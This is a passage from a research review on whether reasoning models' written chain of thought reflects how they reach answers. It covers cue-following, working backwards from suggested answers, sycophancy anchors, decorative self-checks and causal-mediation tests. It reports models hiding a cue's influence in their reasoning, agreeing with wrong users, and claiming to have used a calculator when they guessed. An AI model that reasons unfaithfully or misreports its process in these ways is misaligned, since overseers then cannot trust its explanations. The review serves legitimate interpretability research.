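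The other test included resistant responses, so it could in principle detect a decision to follow the cue. But a probe could also succeed by picking up a simpler signal, such as how likely the model is to know the answer. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, when it reasoned, followed a professor's wrong suggestion on 21% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and 41% of those it had got wrong. If the two groups were equally large, a probe that knew only which group a question belonged to would predict with an AUC of 0.62 whether the model followed the suggestion.

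A probe could also detect whether the cue agrees with the model's own preference. A question with four options produces four cued prompts, and in one of them the cue points to the answer the model would give anyway. If the model switches to the cued answer in 40% of the other three, a probe that detected only this agreement would reach an AUC of 0.68, even if the model had not yet decided whether to follow the cue.

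Sampling many runs on the same prompt is a more direct way to check whether the prompt has fixed the answer. Before the model samples its first token, its activations are the same in every run. If it follows the professor in 40 runs out of 100, those activations cannot have fixed the answer, although they may have fixed the 40% chance. Mirtaheri and Belkin normally had the model pick the most likely token at every step. This gives the same reasoning each time, so they could not observe this variation.

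### The cued option fades and returns

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the cue had pointed to. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions where the cue was an expert's opinion, a probe at layer 20 was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell midway through to near the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the cued option as it approaches its answer.

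The probe predicted the cued option, not the final answer, so this U-shaped curve does not show an answer forming, disappearing and forming again. High accuracy at the start is unsurprising because the prompt has just stated the option. Accuracy was also high at the end, even for responses that did not follow the cue. The model may encode the professor's choice in order to reject it.

The drop in the middle doesn't show that the cue had stopped mattering. The model can still read the cue from the prompt, and a probe applied to one token at a time may miss information stored elsewhere. Mirtaheri and Belkin present the curve as an illustration from one model, one set of questions and one type of cue.

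### Working backwards from a suggested answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, used attribution graphs to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a suggested answer. An attribution graph traces which internal features contributed to a token the model wrote. A feature could be a pattern of activations that represents a particular number.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a case in which researchers gave the model a difficult mathematics problem and asked it to check a suggested answer. The model wrote reasoning that supported an incorrect solution, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion instead of solving the problem. For example, if the last step is to multiply by 5 and the user suggests 4, the model can divide 4 by 5, write 0.8 as the result of the previous step, and then multiply 0.8 by 5 to "confirm"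 the user's answer. Without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed.

To check a graph, the researchers activate, suppress or swap features in the original model and see whether the later effects match the graph's predictions. A match gives causal evidence about how the model produced a particular step, which a probe cannot provide. But a graph covers one output on one prompt, so it doesn't show how often models work backwards.

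The case also doesn't show when the model decided. The model may have decided early, since it had the target answer before it wrote any working. But it could also have read the suggested answer from the prompt only when it wrote the intermediate step. That step then affects the rest of the text, because multiplying 0.8 by 5 gives 4.

### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the cue

The nudging account comes from Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*. They tested whether reasoning written with a cue would still lead to the cued answer after they removed the cue, which was a professor's opinion favouring a wrong option on MMLU questions. They used the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on R1's output.

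The model answered each question 100 times with the cue and 100 times without it. Macar and colleagues kept 40 questions where the cue made the wrong option at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they hand-picked one piece of reasoning that ended in the cued option without mentioning the cue. They then removed the cue from the question, added the first sentence of that reasoning after it, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

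The model never saw the professor's opinion in these runs, so any increase in the cued answer had to come from the transplanted sentences. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post about the same line of experiments, gives an example. If the model chooses the wrong option in 10% of runs from scratch and in 30% after eight transplanted sentences, those sentences have raised the rate by 20 percentage points.

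Macar and colleagues found that the cued answer became more common as they transplanted more sentences, usually gradually rather than in a jump at one sentence. These models often write "Wait" when they begin to reconsider, and the word was 30% less common when the prompt contained a cue. They conclude that the model's reasoning was genuine but biased.

A small bias in each sentence can have a large effect on the final answer. Suppose a model writes 21 sentences of reasoning, each sentence independently supports either the cued option or the model's usual answer, and the majority decides. If each sentence has a 40% chance of supporting the cued option, the model will choose it 17% of the time. If the cue raises that chance to 50%, the model will choose it half the time. None of the sentences has to look unusual, and a probe could partly predict the switch from the strength of the bias, even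 though the model had not settled on an answer beforehand.

### Does the influence really build up gradually?

The curves rise gradually, but a similar rise could occur without a cue. Reasoning that ends in option B will usually contain more support for B as it goes on, so transplanting more of it should make the model choose B more often. A useful control would transplant reasoning that reached the same wrong option without the cue. If those curves rose in the same way, the gradual rise would reflect how this model's reasoning builds support for an answer, not the effect of the cue.

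The choice of questions creates another difficulty. Suppose the model chooses the wrong option in 30% of runs without the cue and 40% with it. That difference is enough for Macar and colleagues to include the question, but the cue would account for only about a quarter of the wrong answers in the cued runs. A piece of reasoning picked from those runs might well have reached the wrong option without the cue.

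The transplant also doesn't rule out an early decision. A model that has already settled on B may write a persuasive case for it, and each added sentence could then sway a model that never saw the cue. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes informal tests in which stronger models could easily answer the original question but still often accepted the flawed reasoning. Fewer uses of "Wait" would also be consistent with an early decision, because a model that has decided has less reason to reconsider.

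In further token-level experiments from the same post, the sentences that most increased the chance of the cued answer also tended to be the ones that the cue had made more likely. This shows that the cue affects what the model writes and that the writing can affect the answer. But a model defending an answer it has already chosen would also favour such sentences.

Macar and colleagues point out that cues fail to change the answer in more than 80% of cases, which they see as support for a genuine but biased reasoning process. These failures show that a cue doesn't automatically impose its answer, but we can infer little from them about the cases where a cue succeeds. A cue could fail on questions the model answers reliably without it and still settle the answer immediately on others.

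### Sentences where agreement sets in

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) found much sharper changes. The study tested four reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In each conversation, the user described personal worries or uncertainty, asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. Without this pressure, the model had answered the same question correctly in more than half of ten attempts.

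To find where the model began to agree, Duszenko ran 20 continuations from just before each sentence and 20 from just after it. The importance of sentence k is

Imp(k) = (share correct when continuing from before k) − (share correct when continuing from after k).

If 18 of 20 continuations are correct before the sentence and 6 of 20 after it, the sentence's importance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5.

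In one conversation, a tsunami had destroyed the village of the user's grandmother. The user asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" instead of the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. The model favoured the right answer at first, but in its fifth sentence it referred to the village and began to favour the user's suggestion. The log of the right answer's probability divided by the suggested answer's fell from 5.4 to −2.4. If the logarithm is natural, the odds went from about 220 to 1 for the right answer to about 11 to 1 against it.

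In the Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained at least one anchor, and the anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. Duszenko also trained probes to recognise sycophancy at the end of the prompt and at the anchor, with chance accuracy at 50%.

| Model | Accuracy at end of prompt | Accuracy at anchor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% |
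| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% |

Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that these results rule out a bias already encoded in the prompt. This conclusion is plausible for the Llama model but too strong for the others. For the smallest model, the probe was right 68% of the time before the reasoning, and its accuracy later rose by less than nine percentage points. The later probe can also detect the anchor's wording. With a lower threshold for anchors, a classifier using only word frequencies did about as well as the probe for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and better for Falcon.

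The number of anchors also makes it unlikely that each one commits the model to an answer. Duszenko counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors for the Llama model, but only 101 sycophantic responses. If the anchors all came from these responses, there would be about 14 in each. Every anchor lowers the share of correct continuations by at least 50 percentage points, so the share would have to recover repeatedly between anchors, which would mean that the earlier anchors had not committed the model to the wrong answer.

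These sharp drops and the gradual curves from Macar and colleagues come from different kinds of text, so they may not conflict. Macar and colleagues chose reasoning that never mentioned the cue. Duszenko's anchors often discuss the user openly, as in the tsunami example, and contain the word "user" ten times as often as sentences that commit the model to the right answer. The anchors may show where a model starts to argue from the user's situation, but they are weaker evidence about cues that go unmentioned.

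### How far the accounts are compatible

A cue could give the model an early preference that the reasoning then strengthens or reverses. Feng and colleagues found signs of this in three ordinary models by converting their activations into probabilities for the competing answers. When the prompt contained a cue, the last layer already leaned towards the cued answer at the first token of output. When the model followed the cue both with and without reasoning, this preference grew as it wrote. When it followed the cue only with reasoning, it started out favouring its own answer and switched to the cued one as it wrote.

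These trajectories partly follow from how Feng and colleagues grouped the cases, which was by the answers the model gave with and without reasoning. If the model gave the cued answer only with reasoning, it would be expected to prefer a different answer at the start. Still, such cases show that a cue can change the model's answer during the reasoning, even if the model did not prefer the cued answer at first.

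A cue can also take effect very late. On questions with a correct answer, Feng and colleagues found that the most common flaw in reasoning that followed a cue was inconsistency, where the text supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the cued one. This pattern doesn't fit a text written to justify an early decision or a gradual build-up of biased steps.

The timing may depend on the type of cue. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tracked the probability that a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 gave to a planted wrong answer, using reasoning that ended in that answer without mentioning the cue. The probability typically reached 0.5 about 35% of the way through the reasoning when the cue was misleading evidence, and 72% of the way through when the cue was an answer. The study had no matching reasoning without a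 cue for comparison, so the later rise may partly reflect the model's usual tendency to commit to an answer near the end.

The type of model could matter as well. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues report in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that distilled models, which are trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, rely heavily on their written reasoning for commonsense and analytical questions, while ordinary models and other reasoning models often use it to justify an answer they have already settled on. Macar and colleagues tested a distilled model, as did the medical study, and three of Duszenko's four models are distilled. Much of the evidence for gradual influence therefore comes from the models where we would most expect to find it.

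### An experiment that could separate them

Macar and colleagues removed the cue and kept the text written with it. The reverse would be more informative. An experimenter could leave the cue in the prompt, supply the first half of some reasoning that the model had written without the cue, and let the model continue many times. The two accounts make different predictions for a question on which the cue usually succeeds:

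| Prompt | Reasoning supplied | If the cue fixes the answer at once | If the cue nudges each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | None | Cued answer in nearly every run | Cued answer in some runs |
| With cue | First half, written without cue | Still in nearly every run | In fewer runs |
| Without cue | First half, written with cue | More often than without this text | More often than without this text |

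The prediction in the last row, for the transplant experiment, is the same under both accounts. Macar and colleagues also collected the data for the first row when they selected their questions, but they report only that the cue raised the rate by at least 10 points. A rate well below 100% on any of these questions would show that the prompt alone had not fixed the answer.

The experimenter would need to choose the supplied reasoning at random, including texts that favour different options, and run the same test with reasoning written with the cue present. Otherwise, the model might give the cued answer less often only because the supplied reasoning contained an unusually good argument against it.

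If the model often gave the cued answer even with reasoning written without the cue, the cue might still have acted only when the model wrote its conclusion. An experimenter could test this by blocking the model's attention to the cue and any later prompt tokens while it wrote the conclusion. If the model then stopped giving the cued answer, it had still been drawing on the prompt when it chose. The experimenter would also need to block an equally long stretch of a prompt without a cue and check that the answers stayed the same, to make sure that the blocking itself had not disrupted the model.

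## Do backtracking and second thoughts reflect real changes of answer?

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "Wait, that's wrong" or "Let me double-check". These phrases may be signs that the model is still choosing its answer. But if it settled its answer earlier, they may be a habit from training, unrelated to its final answer.

Researchers have studied four kinds of event, shown here with the sum whose running results are 391, 333, 1,332, 1,551 and 517:

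| Event | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Backtracking (correcting or abandoning earlier work) | "391 − 58 is 343. No, that's wrong, it's 333." |
| Reconsideration (questioning earlier work) | "Hmm, should I have subtracted before multiplying by 4?" |
| Realisation (a new insight) | "Oh, 1,551 is just 3 × 517." |
| Rechecking (testing a result it already has) | "Let me verify: 3 × 517 = 1,551." |

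If someone stopped the model just before one of these events and again just after it, would it give a different answer?

### Second thoughts in confident reasoning

Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the first three kinds of event in answers to MMLU-Redux questions. They then compared responses in which their attention probe stayed at least 90% confident in the final answer throughout (215 of 522 for DeepSeek-R1) with all the others. The table gives the number of events per step, where a step is one paragraph.

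| Event | R1, confident throughout | R1, other | gpt-oss-120b, confident throughout | gpt-oss-120b, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

For both models, second thoughts were about half as common when the probe was confident throughout as when it was not. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these events are genuine, and write in their abstract that the events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence.

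A twofold difference is much weaker than that. R1's overall rate was 0.038 second thoughts per step, which implies that the confident responses, in which the probe's confidence never dropped below 90%, contained about 28% of the steps and 15% of the second thoughts. The second group also includes responses without large shifts, such as one in which the probe's confidence rose smoothly from 85% to 99%.

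The labels probably make the difference look larger than it is. Gemini was told to be conservative and flag only genuine changes of course, so it may have skipped cases where the model being studied wrote "wait" and then returned to the same answer. Such cases should be most common when that model is already confident.

Question difficulty could also explain the pattern, even if individual second thoughts have no link to changes of answer. A hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and lead the model to write "Hmm" more often.

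### Do they happen at the same time?

To test this, Boppana and colleagues looked for steps at which the probability of the probe's top answer changed by 20 percentage points. They then checked whether a labelled event followed within ten steps more often than in stretches without such a shift.

For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift, as one would expect if the model changed its leaning before writing about it. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without one, but on GPQA-Diamond they were less common after a shift. The results also varied substantially with the size of the shift and the number of steps. Boppana and colleagues conclude that shifts and reconsiderations do not line up reliably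 in time.

Even a perfect match would not have shown that the model changed its answer, because a change in the probe's confidence counts as a shift even if the leading answer stays the same. For example, the probe's confidence in option B could rise from 60% to 80%.

Individual cases can be clearer. In one, R1 had to work out what a line of code prints in Python 3. The line used the syntax of the older Python 2. As R1 went through the options, the probe's confidence in the answer that would be correct in Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 compared the two versions and wrote that the syntax had changed. Its text and the probe's reading both moved to another answer at around the same time. The written correction accompanied a change of answer, although the probe can't show which caused the other.

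### Confident guesses that the model later drops

Scalena and colleagues looked for changes of answer directly by making the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning. They call a forced answer a mid-guess if it differs from the final answer and the model's confidence in it reaches a threshold halfway between its confidence with no reasoning and its confidence after all of it.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b often went straight from no confident answer to its final one. But in many cases it first made one or more intermediate guesses, with an average probability of 0.69. These guesses almost disappeared after the commitment boundary, the sentence at which the model's confidence rises most.

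The same guesses also tended to recur when the model tried a problem again. Scalena and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of guesses two attempts share divided by the number of distinct guesses across both. If one attempt passes through 24, 30 and 36 and another through 24, 30 and 40, they share two of four distinct guesses, so the similarity is 0.5. The median for gpt-oss-20b was 0.71. The shared guesses also appeared at similar points in the reasoning.

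This makes it unlikely that most mid-guesses are random noise from the interruption. Scalena and colleagues interpret them as hypotheses that the model seriously considers and then revises. But on mathematics problems, many could be intermediate results. If someone stops the model after it works out 333 in our sum and asks for a final answer, it may reply "333" because that is its latest number. It would do so at the same point in every attempt, since each one has to pass through 333, even though the model never considered 333 as the answer to the whole problem.

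Their own data include apparent changes of answer that are only steps in a calculation. They report that gemma-4-26B-A4B-it frequently gave intermediate numbers on AIME 2025, such as 21 when the final line was 21 + 56 − 7 = 70.

Mid-guesses are less likely to be intermediate results on GPQA-Diamond, where every answer is a letter. gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on that benchmark had a median length of 1,092 tokens when it contained no mid-guesses, 1,395 when it contained one and 1,800 when it contained more. Its reasoning on competition mathematics was also longer when it contained mid-guesses. The model may have used the extra text to choose between candidates, but longer reasoning also has more sentences in which a mid-guess could appear, so the same pattern would arise if mid-guesses appeared at random.

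### The words are the same before and after

Scalena and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" appear among the first three words of a sentence at similar rates before and after the commitment boundary, where the answer stabilises. This suggests that they are not reliable signs that the answer is still open. In Qwen3-14B, about 12% of sentences began with "but" both before and after the boundary. "Let's" was slightly more common before the boundary in two of the three models, but no word shifted in the same direction in all three.

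A reader therefore can't tell from these words alone whether the model might still change its answer. The count includes every "but", and a sentence that begins "But 17 is prime" may be an ordinary step in an argument rather than a second thought. So the count doesn't show that second thoughts before the boundary also fail to reflect real changes of answer.

### Checks after the first written answer

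A simpler approach is to read the answers that the model writes down as it reasons. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did this for eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every line that stated a candidate answer. They call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection, and classify it by what happened to the answer:

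- It confirmed the answer, if the model gave the same wrong answer again or a correct one both times.
- It corrected the answer, if the model went from wrong to right.
- It replaced one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one.

Over 90% of reflections were confirmations, and mostly less than 2% were corrections. This held for all the models and problem sets.

The candidate answers in a model's reasoning seem to predict well what it would answer if stopped there. When Kang and colleagues cut the reasoning off after a candidate and had the model reply, it gave a different answer in less than 0.5% of cases. They tested only successful reasoning in which the correct answer had appeared more than six times, so the rate could be higher when a model is less sure.

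The figure of 2% makes reflection look less useful than it is, because a model cannot correct an answer that is already right. If its first answer is correct, every later restatement adds another confirmation to the total. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model put right:

net share corrected = (final accuracy − first accuracy) ÷ (100% − first accuracy).

It is a net share because any right answers that the model spoiled are subtracted. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1, in the same version that Boppana and colleagues used, with the last column calculated from the accuracies that Kang and colleagues report:

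| Problems | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Net share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.4% | 82.6% | 19% |
| AMC | 96.4% | 95.8% | None (slight loss) |
| AIME 2024 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |

R1 seems to have corrected two-thirds of its wrong first answers on MATH-500, the easiest set, but it corrected hardly any on AIME. This difference is plausible because an error on an easy problem is more likely to be a slip that a quick check reveals, while an error on a hard problem may come from a misunderstanding that the model repeats when it checks.

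But the figure for MATH-500 rests on only 24 wrong first answers out of 500, and some of these may not have been answers. When people reviewed a sample of the extracted candidates, they rejected about 6%. If the extractor mistook an intermediate result for an answer in a few per cent of problems, the model would appear to correct errors it never made.

Stopping the model early gives some causal evidence. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as it wrote its first candidate answer. This cut token use by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The later text therefore helped on only a few problems.

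### Why write checks that change nothing?

Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on reasoning that contained between one and six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on reasoning with six candidate answers scored about 4 percentage points higher than those trained on reasoning with one. Nearly all of this gain came from more accurate first answers, and only 0.3 points came from the reflections that followed them.

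Training on reasoning that contained real corrections helped no more than training on reasoning that contained only confirmations. After a wrong candidate answer, the next one was right 4% to 6% of the time, whatever the mix of corrections and confirmations in the training data. Models can therefore learn to write checks, and improve from training on them, without getting better at finding their own errors. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections help by showing a model several ways to solve the same problem.

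### Does the model use its own checks?

A check that confirms the answer could still serve as a backup, but a test that alters one step at a time may miss that role, as with the carried digits in Dalton's study.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, designed a measure that allows for this. They take a step s and all the text before it, C, and make altered versions, s′ and C′, by changing the numbers slightly. They then force an answer right after the step and record the probability of the model's original final answer, y*. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of two differences:

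- necessity = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)
- sufficiency = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

The first shows whether the step affects the answer when the earlier text is sound, and the second shows whether it can correct the answer when the earlier text contains errors.

Suppose our model reaches 517 and then checks it by multiplying out the brackets, which gives 1,564 − 232 + 219 = 1,551 and again 517. When the earlier working is intact, altering the check lowers the probability of 517 only from 0.98 to 0.96. When the earlier working is altered, altering the check lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.04. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.56, which is 0.29. A test of necessity alone would have given 0.02 and missed the check's contribution.

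Some real checks score almost zero on both parts. In one example, a model calculates the side of an octagon made by cutting the corners off a square. It gets about 4.142 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute" the result "more accurately", and gets 4.14 again. Each step of this check scored below 0.005. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative because the model writes them but doesn't seem to use them to reach its answer.

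In other cases, they changed the numbers in the working that came before a correct check, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check. This shows more directly that a model can write a sound check and then not follow it. But the situation is artificial, because the model wrote the check to go with the original working, which agreed with it.

### What the score leaves out

Zhao and colleagues also report that only 2.3% of the steps in one model's reasoning on AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on R1's output, scored above 0.7. Steps that matter can score lower, because the score averages necessity and sufficiency, and a step has to do well on both to exceed 0.7. A step that is absolutely necessary but can't rescue the answer alone scores 0.5, and so does a perfect backup, which scores 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency.

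The score can also understate the importance of early steps, because the model must answer right after the step being tested. In our sum, 17 × 23 = 391 is essential. But if the model cannot finish the calculation without writing more steps, the probability of 517 will be close to 0 whether the text says 391 or 393. The step then scores about 0, just like an empty check at the end. A very low score is therefore better evidence that a step is decoration if the step comes late in the reasoning, when the model can already give its answer.

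Zhao and colleagues steered the activations at checks the models had ignored, to see whether the models would then use them. The steering vector was the difference between average activations at high-scoring steps and at steps that scored 0. Steering in the best layer restored the right answer in about 51% of cases where the model had followed the altered working instead of its own correct check.

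The 51% is hard to interpret because the paper describes no random-vector control for this test. In a related test, the vector was meant to make models disregard an altered step that had led them to a wrong answer. Random vectors of the same size flipped 21% to 77% of those answers in the best layer, depending on the model and the problems, so some of the recovered checks might have recovered after any disturbance. The evidence for the vector is stronger when the aim was to make models use an altered step and so get the answer wrong. It flipped 50% to 55% of the distilled Qwen model's answers, compared with 4% or less for random vectors.

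### Position and difficulty

Boppana and colleagues describe second thoughts as mostly genuine, while the other studies find that many change nothing. They disagree partly because they counted different things. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to flag only changes of course, wherever they occurred. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first candidate answer, including restatements that aren't second thoughts.

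Timing explains more, since a second thought is much more likely to accompany a real change of answer before the model has written the answer it will keep than after. R1's reversal on the Python question and the mid-guesses that gpt-oss-20b dropped both came while the answer could still change. Most of the checks that Kang and colleagues studied came after the model had written the answer it would keep.

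This explanation is partly circular, because nobody can know where an answer stabilised until the reasoning is complete. If a late check had overturned a wrong answer, the answer would have stabilised at that check, and researchers would count the check as useful. Scalena and colleagues also kept only reasoning that greatly raised the model's confidence in the correct answer, so their results exclude cases where a model found the right answer and then abandoned it. R1's slight loss on the AMC problems shows that this happens.

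Problem difficulty affects where second thoughts can occur. R1 wrote its first candidate answer after about half of its reasoning tokens on MATH-500, and after 77% on the harder AIME 2025. On hard problems, then, most of the reasoning text comes before there is a written answer to confirm or correct.

Kang and colleagues conclude that models reflect more on easier problems, which they find counterintuitive. R1 stated an average of 6.3 candidate answers on MATH-500 and 3.0 on the harder AIME 2025, and six of the eight models showed the same tendency. But all eight wrote more tokens after the first candidate on AIME, so their checking was longer on the harder problems even though most of them restated their answers less often.

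### Changing the route without changing the answer

A model can also revise its working before it has an answer. Suppose it starts our sum with "17 × 23 = 381. No, that's wrong, it's 391." If someone made it answer just before the correction and again just after, it might guess 500 both times. Comparing the two guesses would suggest that the correction did nothing, but without it, correct working from 381 would have led to about 504 instead of 517.

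None of the methods in this section reliably detects such a correction. Probes trained on the final answer, forced answers and the True-Thinking Score all measure how an event affects the answer at that moment. Kang and colleagues start counting only once the model has written a candidate answer, so they leave out any approach it abandoned earlier. This matters most on hard problems, where abandoning a bad approach may be the most useful thing a model does.

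An example from Zhao and colleagues shows how a change of approach can look decorative. A model checks the area of a quadrilateral by a second method. It considers splitting the shape along one axis, notices a possible problem, and considers the other axis. It then adds the areas of two triangles, 1.5 and 4.5, and gets 6, as before. Many of these steps scored below 0.005. The model may have written them without using them, or it may have used them to find a split that worked. The score can't distinguish these cases because the answer was 6 either way.

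An experimenter can detect a change of route only by letting the model continue. In the sum, the experimenter would delete "No, that's wrong, it's 391", generate many continuations from 381, and compare them with continuations from the corrected text. If the model usually caught the error a line later, the correction was unnecessary. If it usually kept using 381, the correction determined the final answer, even though no forced answer changed when the model wrote it. Probes for intermediate values, like those Kudo and colleagues trained on small systems of equations, could show whether the activations already held 391 before the model wrote "No".

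## Does an early answer make the written reasoning causally idle?

If a model already has its answer when it starts to reason, it is tempting to conclude that the reasoning does nothing. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model settles its answer before it writes the reasoning.
2. Nothing that happens after an outcome is settled can help to cause it.
3. So the reasoning does not help to cause the answer.

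### Two things called "the answer"

The second premise is hard to fault, since causes don't come after their effects. But the argument uses "answer" in two senses. In the first premise, it means a state inside the model at the end of the prompt, while in the conclusion it means the words the model writes after its reasoning. The order of events therefore doesn't rule out the reasoning affecting those words.

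An early answer doesn't make the written reasoning causally idle unless the early state also guarantees the later words. Most of the evidence doesn't show that it does. Probes and forced answers show that an answer is readable or available early, but the model may still change it. On the Anachronisms task, Cox and colleagues' early probes predicted the model's answers almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning flipped more than half of those answers.

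A guaranteed answer can still depend on the written reasoning. For example, a model that is reliable at written arithmetic will reach 517 in our sum on nearly every run, but only because it writes out the steps.

The argument works only with a much stronger first premise, that the model would give the same answer whatever the text contained. But that premise assumes most of what the argument was supposed to prove. An early probe reading can't establish it. Experimenters have to change the text and see whether the answer changes.

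### How an early leaning can work through the text

A model that leans towards an answer may write reasoning that favours it, and then take its final answer from that reasoning. In that case, the early leaning affects the final answer through the written reasoning.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports signs of this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It treats the probabilities that a model gives the options when it answers directly as the model's initial belief. It then divides the process into two stages,

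P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R),

where Q is the question, R the reasoning and A the answer. Four other language models voted on which option each piece of reasoning supported. This made it possible to tell whether a wrong answer came from bad reasoning or from a failure to follow good reasoning.

When Mistral-7B strongly favoured one option at the start on CommonsenseQA, it wrote shorter reasoning, with more explanation of that option and fewer reasons against the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support that option. On questions where the model was more confidently wrong, its final accuracy was lower, but its answers still mostly matched what the reasoning supported, so most of these errors appeared in the reasoning before the answer.

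These correlations have other explanations. Strong beliefs are common on easy questions, where good reasoning would also be short and agree with the first guess. The early belief could also have produced the text and the answer separately, which would explain why they match. To test whether the text affects the answer, experimenters have to vary the text independently of the prompt.

### Separating the two paths

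A cue makes this possible. The experimenter collects reasoning that the model wrote with the cue in the prompt and reasoning that it wrote without the cue, then places each after both versions of the prompt. Let P(c, r) be the chance that the model gives the cued answer. Here c is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if not, and r is 1 if the model wrote the reasoning with the cue present and 0 if not. Then

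total effect = P(1, 1) − P(0, 0)

direct effect = P(1, 0) − P(0, 0)

indirect effect = P(0, 1) − P(0, 0).

Here is an invented case:

| | Reasoning written without the cue | Reasoning written with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the cue | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Prompt with the cue | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The cue's total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Adding only the cue raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.20, so the direct effect is 0.10. Swapping only the reasoning raises it from 0.10 to 0.70, so the indirect effect is 0.60, and most of the cue's influence passes through the text.

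Suppose the proportions are reversed, so that the chance of the cued answer is 0.70 with only the cue and 0.20 with only the cued reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.60 and the indirect effect 0.10. In normal use, the two models would look the same, because each gives the cued answer 10% of the time without the cue and 80% of the time with it. They might also write the same reasoning. A probe could predict the cued answer from the prompt in both cases, because the cue makes that answer likely from the start.

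### "Not needed" and "not used"

In both examples, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but they don't always. The table adds two more invented cases. Its last column shows how much the chance of the cued answer falls when the experimenter keeps the cue in the prompt but swaps in reasoning written without the cue.

| Case | Neither | Cue only | Cued reasoning only | Both | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Fall when only the text changes |
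|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly through the text | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mostly direct | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Either path is enough | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Both paths are necessary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

When either path is enough, the cue and the text are redundant causes. Replacing the text changes nothing, because the cue alone still produces the answer. An experimenter who ran only this test would conclude that the text was causally idle, although the text alone raises the chance of the cued answer from 0.10 to 0.80. When both paths are necessary, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the total effect is 0.70.

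If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is removed, the reasoning wasn't needed, but the model may still have used it. Suppose a model retrieves "Canberra" from the question and also writes it in its reasoning. If someone deletes the reasoning, the model can still get the answer from the question. This result doesn't show whether the model would use the question or the written reasoning when both are present.

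Sentences in a model's reasoning can also be redundant with one another. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence and let the model continue, the same idea often reappeared later, so a single removal would have underestimated that idea's importance. They therefore developed a second measure that compares the original with runs in which the idea never appears.

Changing text often reveals more than removing it, because false information may change a model's answer even if the model could have answered without the text. In Scalena and colleagues' test, for example, wrong numbers after the commitment boundary changed some answers, although the model didn't need that text to produce its original answers.

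### Direct and indirect effects of real cues

Zaman and Srivastava measured direct and indirect effects, as defined above, in cases where a model switched to the cued answer without mentioning the cue. They used three sets of questions and the same small models and cues as in their test with dots.

When the cue was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and set of questions. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger varied by model and question set. For Gemma 3 4B, the direct effect was larger on two of the three sets, while for Llama 3 8B, the indirect effect was larger on two. The direct effect was generally larger when the cue was metadata that stated the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the cue was a pattern of black squares marking an option.

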